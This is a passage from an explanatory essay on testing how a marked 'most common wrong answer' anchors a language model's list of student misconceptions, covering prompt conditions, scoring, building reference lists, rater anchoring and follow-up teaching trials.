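|---|---|
| No examples | Instructions only |
| Format only | Six sets of headings with neutral filler text |
| Correct only | Six right answers with sound reasoning |
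| Incorrect only | Six errors caused by different misconceptions |
| Mixed | The six cases described above |

Comparing the format-only version with a prompt that has no examples would show how much of the effect comes from the layout alone. If the mixed version did no better than the format-only version, the content of the analyses would have added nothing. The correct-only and incorrect-only versions would show whether both kinds of example are needed or whether one kind accounts for the whole effect. For instance, six varied errors might help the model find more misconceptions but also lead it to invent one for a badly worded question.

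The same test should include two simpler alternatives. One gives the model the list of general lessons without the examples. The other, modelled on Kraishan's instruction to restate every number, tells the model to restate the most common wrong answer before analysing it. Kraishan's instruction slightly reduced numerical anchoring on average but increased it in DeepSeek-V3, so this alternative also needs checking on the model in use.

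The test set should include questions whose most common wrong answer comes from no misconception, from one, and from several, and the analyst needs independent evidence of which is which. If nearly all of these answers had two causes, a model that had only learned to list two things would score highest. The examples should be written without using any of the test questions, and each version of the prompt that includes examples should be tested with them in several orders. The main expense would be establishing the causes and scoring the model's lists. If the six examples doubled the length of the input, running all five versions on 140 questions would cost less than ten dollars at the price the medical course study paid.

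## Measuring the anchoring and the misconceptions it hides

A course team can measure how much the most common wrong answer distorts a model's analysis of the team's quiz by running the same questions through several versions of a prompt that differ only in what they include about students' answers. Running the prompts is easy, but the team also needs to compile a list of the misconceptions its students really hold, which takes most of the work.

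### Five versions of one prompt

The table shows what changes between the versions for the question 50 − 23, with the options 27, 33, 37 and 73.

| Condition | Options listed? | Line about students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | Most common wrong answer: not available |
| Unmarked | Yes | Most common wrong answer: not available |
| True mark | Yes | Most common wrong answer: 33 |
| False mark | Yes | Most common wrong answer: 73 |
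| Counts | Yes | Wrong answers: 33 (20 students), 37 (8), 73 (1) |

The blind and unmarked prompts both hide what students chose, so comparing them shows whether the distractors alone steer the model. Some questions, such as one that asks which of four therapies uses antibodies, make no sense without their options, so the team has to leave those questions out of the blind condition.

Everything else stays the same, including the correct answer, the model version and the temperature. If a lecture transcript is used, it goes into all five prompts. The instruction could read: "List every misconception that could lead students to a wrong answer to this question. The list may be empty." This wording covers the whole class and avoids a target number and the phrase "most common", either of which could change the length of the list by itself.

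The "not available" line keeps the prompts alike in form. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* shows why this matters, because its prompts with an earlier score also contained an attempt number. The study could therefore measure the effect of the whole block of information but not of the score alone.

The false mark is needed because 33 is a tempting answer even without one. Hardly anyone chose 73, so if the model builds its list around 73, the mark is the likely cause. The team should pick the falsely marked distractor at random from the less popular ones and keep the same choice in every run. The researchers who studied model judges similarly gave a model randomly chosen wrong labels for messages it had to classify. Lists from this condition are only for measurement and shouldn't reach anyone planning a lesson.

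A model's reply varies from run to run, so it makes sense to send each prompt five times in separate conversations and average the scores for each question. With 60 questions, that makes 1,500 replies, which would cost about $11 at the price Parker and Zavala-Cerna paid.

### Scoring the lists

Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced a list follows each explanation to the answer a student would give. The score for anchoring is then

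anchored share = explanations that lead to the marked option ÷ all explanations on the list

The effect of the mark is this share minus the share for the same option in the unmarked condition. Suppose the model gives four explanations in the unmarked condition: never borrowing, believing that 0 − 3 is 3, leaving the tens digit unchanged, and confusing subtraction with addition. The first two lead to 33, so the share for 33 is 0.50. If the model lists only those two when the prompt marks 33, the share is 1.00 and the effect is 0.50.

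This score needs only the finished text, unlike trajectory anchoring. But it doesn't measure how much is missing, so the team also has to score coverage. In the class described earlier, 12 students never borrow, 6 have the mistaken belief about zero and 8 leave the tens digit unchanged.

| Explanations on the list | Share leading to 33 | Misconceptions covered | Students covered |
|---|---|---|---|
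| Never borrows | 1.00 | 1 of 3 | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Never borrows; 0 − 3 is 3 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Never borrows; tens digit unchanged | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| All three | 0.67 | 3 of 3 | 26 of 26 (100%) |

The top two lists have the same anchored share, although one of them leaves out six more students. It also helps to report coverage for minority misconceptions alone, because a list with only the failure to borrow covers 46 percent of the students with misconceptions but none of the 14 with a minority misconception.

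The team should decide in advance how to count ambiguous explanations and empty lists. An explanation that could lead to either of two options can count as half for each. An empty list has no anchored share, so the team should leave it out of the average share and report how many lists were empty.

The last score, the invention rate, is the share of wrong answers with a known cause other than a misconception, such as a slip or unclear wording, for which the model still lists a misconception. The team needs evidence of the cause, and old versions of questions are a good source. If a common error disappeared after someone reworded the question, the wording probably caused it. Twenty such cases would give only a rough figure. If the model listed a misconception for 14 of them, the rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 85 percent.

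### A worked result

Suppose a team tests 60 questions and gets an average anchored share of 0.90 with the true mark and 0.50 without it. (These numbers are invented.) The team subtracts one share from the other for each question. The 60 differences average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the 95 percent interval is

0.40 ± 2.00 × 0.35 ÷ √60 = 0.40 ± 0.09

or about 0.31 to 0.49. In a typical list of ten explanations, about five would lead to the top wrong answer without the mark and nine with it. The model has almost certainly dropped some explanations of other answers. A list with two of those would need 18 explanations of the marked answer to reach a share of 0.90.

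The 60 in the formula is the number of questions, however many times the team runs each prompt. Treating five runs of each question as 300 independent results would narrow the interval to about 0.36 to 0.44, but the extra runs don't show how the model would handle other questions. The study of model judges likewise based its intervals on the 20 texts the models rated, although it collected 185,271 valid ratings.

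Questions on the same topic may produce similar results, which would make even the wider interval too narrow. One solution is to draw whole topics at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much the average varies. With the same average and standard deviation, a team with only 15 questions would get an interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.59, which is narrow enough to detect an effect this large but too wide to compare two models.

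### What the pattern of results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The true mark raises the anchored share and lowers coverage | The anchor hides misconceptions |
| The true mark raises the share but coverage stays the same | The model adds explanations of the marked answer without losing the others |
| Both marks raise the share to a similar level | The list follows the mark, whatever students chose |
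| Only the true mark raises the share | The mark has little effect unless it fits what the model already expects |
| Coverage is higher with counts than with the true mark | The model needed information about the other distractors |
| Coverage is as low with counts as with the true mark | The largest count may be acting as an anchor |
| Coverage is low in all five conditions | Removing the anchor won't help much, because the model rarely thinks of these misconceptions |

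If the invention rate is higher with a mark than without one, the mark is leading the model to rationalise errors that have no misconception behind them. If the rate is high with or without a mark, the instruction or the model is a more likely cause.

The effects of the two marks are hard to compare directly because the starting shares differ. If the share for 33 rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the share for 73 rises from 0.15 to 0.80, the false mark has the larger effect, but its share also had more room to rise. The final shares of 0.90 and 0.80 are a better comparison, and they suggest that the model mostly follows whatever the prompt marks.

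Jhang made a similar comparison with numbers, subtracting the anchoring index for an irrelevant number from the index for an informative one. Jhang cautions that the result measures how a model responds to the description of the number's source, not how accurate the model is. The same caution applies here, because a model that accepts a false mark cannot detect that the mark is false and, as with Bose's invented commodities, has no other information to use.

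The false mark is still a realistic test, because real marks can be misleading too. In a small class, 33 might be the most common wrong answer by only one student, and in the next class it might be 37. If the model's list of misconceptions changes completely with the mark, a lesson plan based on that list would also change completely.

### Where the reference list comes from

Coverage depends on how complete and accurate the list of misconceptions is. Interviews, including think-aloud sessions, are the most detailed source for that list. Parker and Zavala-Cerna describe these methods as rich but slow and hard to use with large classes. A small number of interviews can also miss uncommon misconceptions. If 5 percent of the students who got a question wrong share a misconception, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 interviews with randomly chosen students from that group will include none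 who hold it. An interviewer who expects a particular misconception may also suggest it to the student.

Written reasons can be collected from the whole class, so they are the best source for counting how many students hold each belief, but students write very little. *The Correct Answer Trap* uses a set of 20,964 answers from Eedi that covers only 15 questions, with explanations averaging 16 words. The paper notes that an explanation can be too short to show whether the method was valid or flawed. If coders have to choose between "misconception" and "no misconception", they will either attribute misconceptions to students who were only brief or fail to record which cases were unclear.

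The team should therefore include a category for unclear reasons. A larger dataset, MAP-Charting, has a similar category. According to *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026), it contains 36,695 samples of students' reasoning on mathematics questions, labelled "Correct", "Misconception" or "Neither". "Neither" means the reasoning was vague or irrelevant. This doesn't prove that the student made a slip, so a team would need more evidence to use those cases to measure the invention rate.

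Labelled datasets save the work of collecting answers. The Eedi dataset that Ross and Andreas used has 1,857 school mathematics questions, with wrong options labelled using 2,587 different misconceptions. Each label gives the misconception that the option is meant to reveal, which may not be what a particular student believed. Using one label per option also hides the most important problem here, that different misconceptions can produce the same wrong answer. If the label for 33 is "does not borrow", a model gets no credit for identifying the belief about zero.

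Some evidence suggests that it is normal for a skill to have several misconceptions. Xu and Yu found that 2,118 of the 2,258 skills in a public set of Eedi data were linked to at least two misconceptions. They point out that this doesn't show that the misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer. School mathematics labels also don't help with an immunology course, and a public dataset may be in a model's training data, which would make the model's coverage look better than it would be on a new quiz.

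For most courses, the practical choice is to ask every student to explain their test answers in writing, then interview a few whose explanations are unclear. A labelled dataset can help name the misconceptions this reveals. The team should finish the list of misconceptions before anyone looks at the model's output.

### Credit for new finds and for empty lists

Even a careful reference list of misconceptions will be incomplete, so a model may name a real one that isn't on it. The model may also be right to name none. *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2026; first released as a preprint in 2025) presents a scoring method that allows for both cases.

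They tested whether models could find misconceptions in Python programs. One example is the belief that `range(n)` produces the numbers from 1 to n, when it really runs from 0 to n − 1. They built 339 sets of four to eight programs, each set representing one student. A model had planted a misconception in 279 of the sets, while the other 60 contained only correct programs. The models under test had to name the misconception behind the largest number of programs in a set or report that there was none. The scoring worked like this:

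- **True positive:** the model names the planted misconception, or names a different one that a check confirms is visible in the code.
- **False positive:** the model names a misconception that doesn't match and fails the check.
- **True negative:** the model correctly reports no misconception.
- **False negative:** the model reports none when there was one. A confirmed new find that overlooks the planted misconception also counts here, as well as counting as a true positive.

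Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did best. It was right on 93.3 percent of the sets with a misconception but only 59.3 percent of the correct sets, so it reported a misconception in about four out of ten sets that had none. Its overall accuracy was 81.4 percent, lower than those two figures would suggest, probably because some new finds counted as both a hit and a miss. A test that included only students with misconceptions would not have revealed these false alarms.

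Al-Hossami and Bunescu say that the false alarms matter less in practice, because a teacher can run the programs and set the correct ones aside. Quiz analysts can't filter out slips this way, so the invention rate matters more for quizzes than for code.

Claude also made 41 confirmed new finds, including the belief that Python's two division operators are interchangeable. Another model confirmed them by judging that the code showed the belief. A model had written the flawed programs, so there were no real students to ask. A course team can set a higher standard and accept a new find only if a student's written reason or answer to a follow-up question supports it.

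Suppose the model lists four explanations for 50 − 23. Two are on the reference list of three: never borrowing and leaving the tens digit unchanged. The third is new. It describes a student who counts up from 23, adds 7 to reach 30, then counts 30, 40 and 50 as three tens and answers 37. One student's written reason describes exactly this. The fourth, confusing subtraction with addition, has no support. The list has three true positives, one false positive and one false negative (the belief about zero), which gives

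precision = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75 percent

recall = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75 percent

Precision is the share of the model's explanations that are right, and recall corresponds to coverage by misconception. Without credit for the new misconception, precision would be 50 percent and recall 67 percent. The team has to add each newly confirmed misconception to the reference list and rescore all five conditions. Otherwise, the condition that produced it gets credit, but the others aren't penalized for missing it.

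### Why raters should list explanations first

The people who build the reference list can also become anchored if they start from the model's misconceptions. The experts who gave the 48 ratings in the medical course study started from them.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran a small experiment that closely resembles this problem. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two received a list of topics from GPT-4, and two worked without it. The pair with the list ended up with 12 topics, and the other pair with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. GPT-4's list lacked five of those, four of which came up rarely in the interviews. With two people on each side, some of the gap may reflect how finely each pair liked to divide topics. But rare topics correspond to minority misconceptions, so a rater who starts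 from the model's list is likely to miss those misconceptions.

A much larger experiment shows how this can inflate a model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotations from community conversations. When people worked alone, their majority decisions included 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When they could see the suggestions, the figure was 81 to 87 percent. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels had not changed.

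Agreement between people also rose. The share of suggested labels that all five people in a group accepted was 8 percent when they worked alone and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence if they have all seen the same model output. The participants were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be harder to sway.

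The model's list is still useful after raters have written their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgements. In several cases the model had correctly identified an example they had missed. A rater of quiz errors can do the same by writing and saving a list before reading the model's, then recording any additions separately.

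It isn't clear how much longer labelling takes when annotators can't see the model's suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50 percent longer without the model's labels and agreed slightly less often, and the researchers decided to show the labels. Choi and colleagues' experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions on a later labelling task, but Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time. For a 60-question test, even several extra hours seem worthwhile, since the purpose is to find what the model left out.

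Independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many misconceptions both raters missed. If one rater finds eight misconceptions, another finds six, and four appear on both lists, they have found ten between them. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, so about two are probably still missing. The estimate is usually too low, because common misconceptions are easier for both raters to find. It is useless if both raters have read the model's list, since their lists could then overlap because of what they read.

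### Keeping earlier scores away from model raters

A team may want a model to do some of the rating, such as matching 1,500 lists against the reference. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested what happens when such a model sees an earlier score. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, covering summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text, but the models weren't told that.

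Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average when the prompt included this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

The exact value of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 had a 93 percent chance of giving a 5 when it saw no earlier score. When it saw one, its rating almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Showing a rater a fairly good earlier score may therefore do as much harm as showing it a bad one.

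Matching a misconception to a reference list is closer to classification than to scoring, and the researchers also tested classification. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three categories. When the prompt included a randomly assigned wrong label, its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label.

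When warned to ignore the earlier label, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 74.4 percent with or without the label. But in a scoring test on one summary, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the shift, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving the information out is safer than warning the model to ignore it. Each rating should use a new conversation containing one list and the reference, with no earlier grade or mention of the condition. Someone should also remove phrases such as "since most students chose 33" from the lists, because they reveal which prompt was used. A model that helps write the reference list should work from students' reasons and finish its own list before it sees the one under test.

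### Testing whether the teaching helps

Better coverage is useful only if it improves teaching, which Parker and Zavala-Cerna propose checking with follow-up quizzes. A fair test needs comparison groups, and the three kinds of feedback that Do and colleagues gave simulated students would work well with real ones. Researchers would randomly assign students who share a misconception to a lesson on that misconception, a lesson of the same length on a different plausible one, or a general review of the correct method. All of the students would later answer new questions on which the misconception would lead to a wrong answer. The test needs real students because simulated ones tend to correct themselves after almost any feedback.

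If 75 percent of the targeted group answer correctly, compared with about 60 percent of the other two groups, the diagnosis was useful. If 75 percent answer correctly after either misconception lesson and 60 percent do after the general review, the misconception lessons helped, but not because they addressed the right belief.

A result with no difference is harder to interpret, because a correct diagnosis may make no difference if the lesson only tells students about it. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a dog yard with a gate. After a wrong answer, some saw a general explanation, and others also saw a model's explanation of their own mistake. The personal explanation brought no detectable benefit, and neither kind reliably did better than showing only the correct answer. On test questions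 similar to the practice problems, people who worked through their errors with a tutoring model that asked questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations. The question-and-answer sessions took nearly twice as long, so a team that uses them should give every group the same amount of time.

Improvement doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right either. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) compared answers to one quiz question over four semesters and found that the error rate fell below 10 percent once students received feedback from a model, even though the model was not very good at predicting which type of error a student had made. The researchers attribute this to the feedback's use of experts' notes about concepts students might have missed, which helped whatever the predicted error was. A study can check for this by giving a control group a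 lesson on the wrong misconception, since that group would improve just as much if the diagnosis didn't matter.

The questions in the follow-up should be new to the students, so that remembering an answer isn't enough. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) used this kind of follow-up in a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools. Students helped by a tutoring model under human supervision were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than students helped by a human tutor alone.

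Differences of that size are hard to detect in one course. If each student answers a single follow-up question, a team needs about 350 students per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 60 to 70 percent. Asking several questions reduces that number. The class average is also the wrong measure for a minority misconception, because if 10 percent of students hold it and the lesson corrects half of them, the average can rise by at most 5 points. The team should first use a follow-up question to identify the students who hold the misconception, then compare lessons within that group, combining several years of the course if the group is too small.
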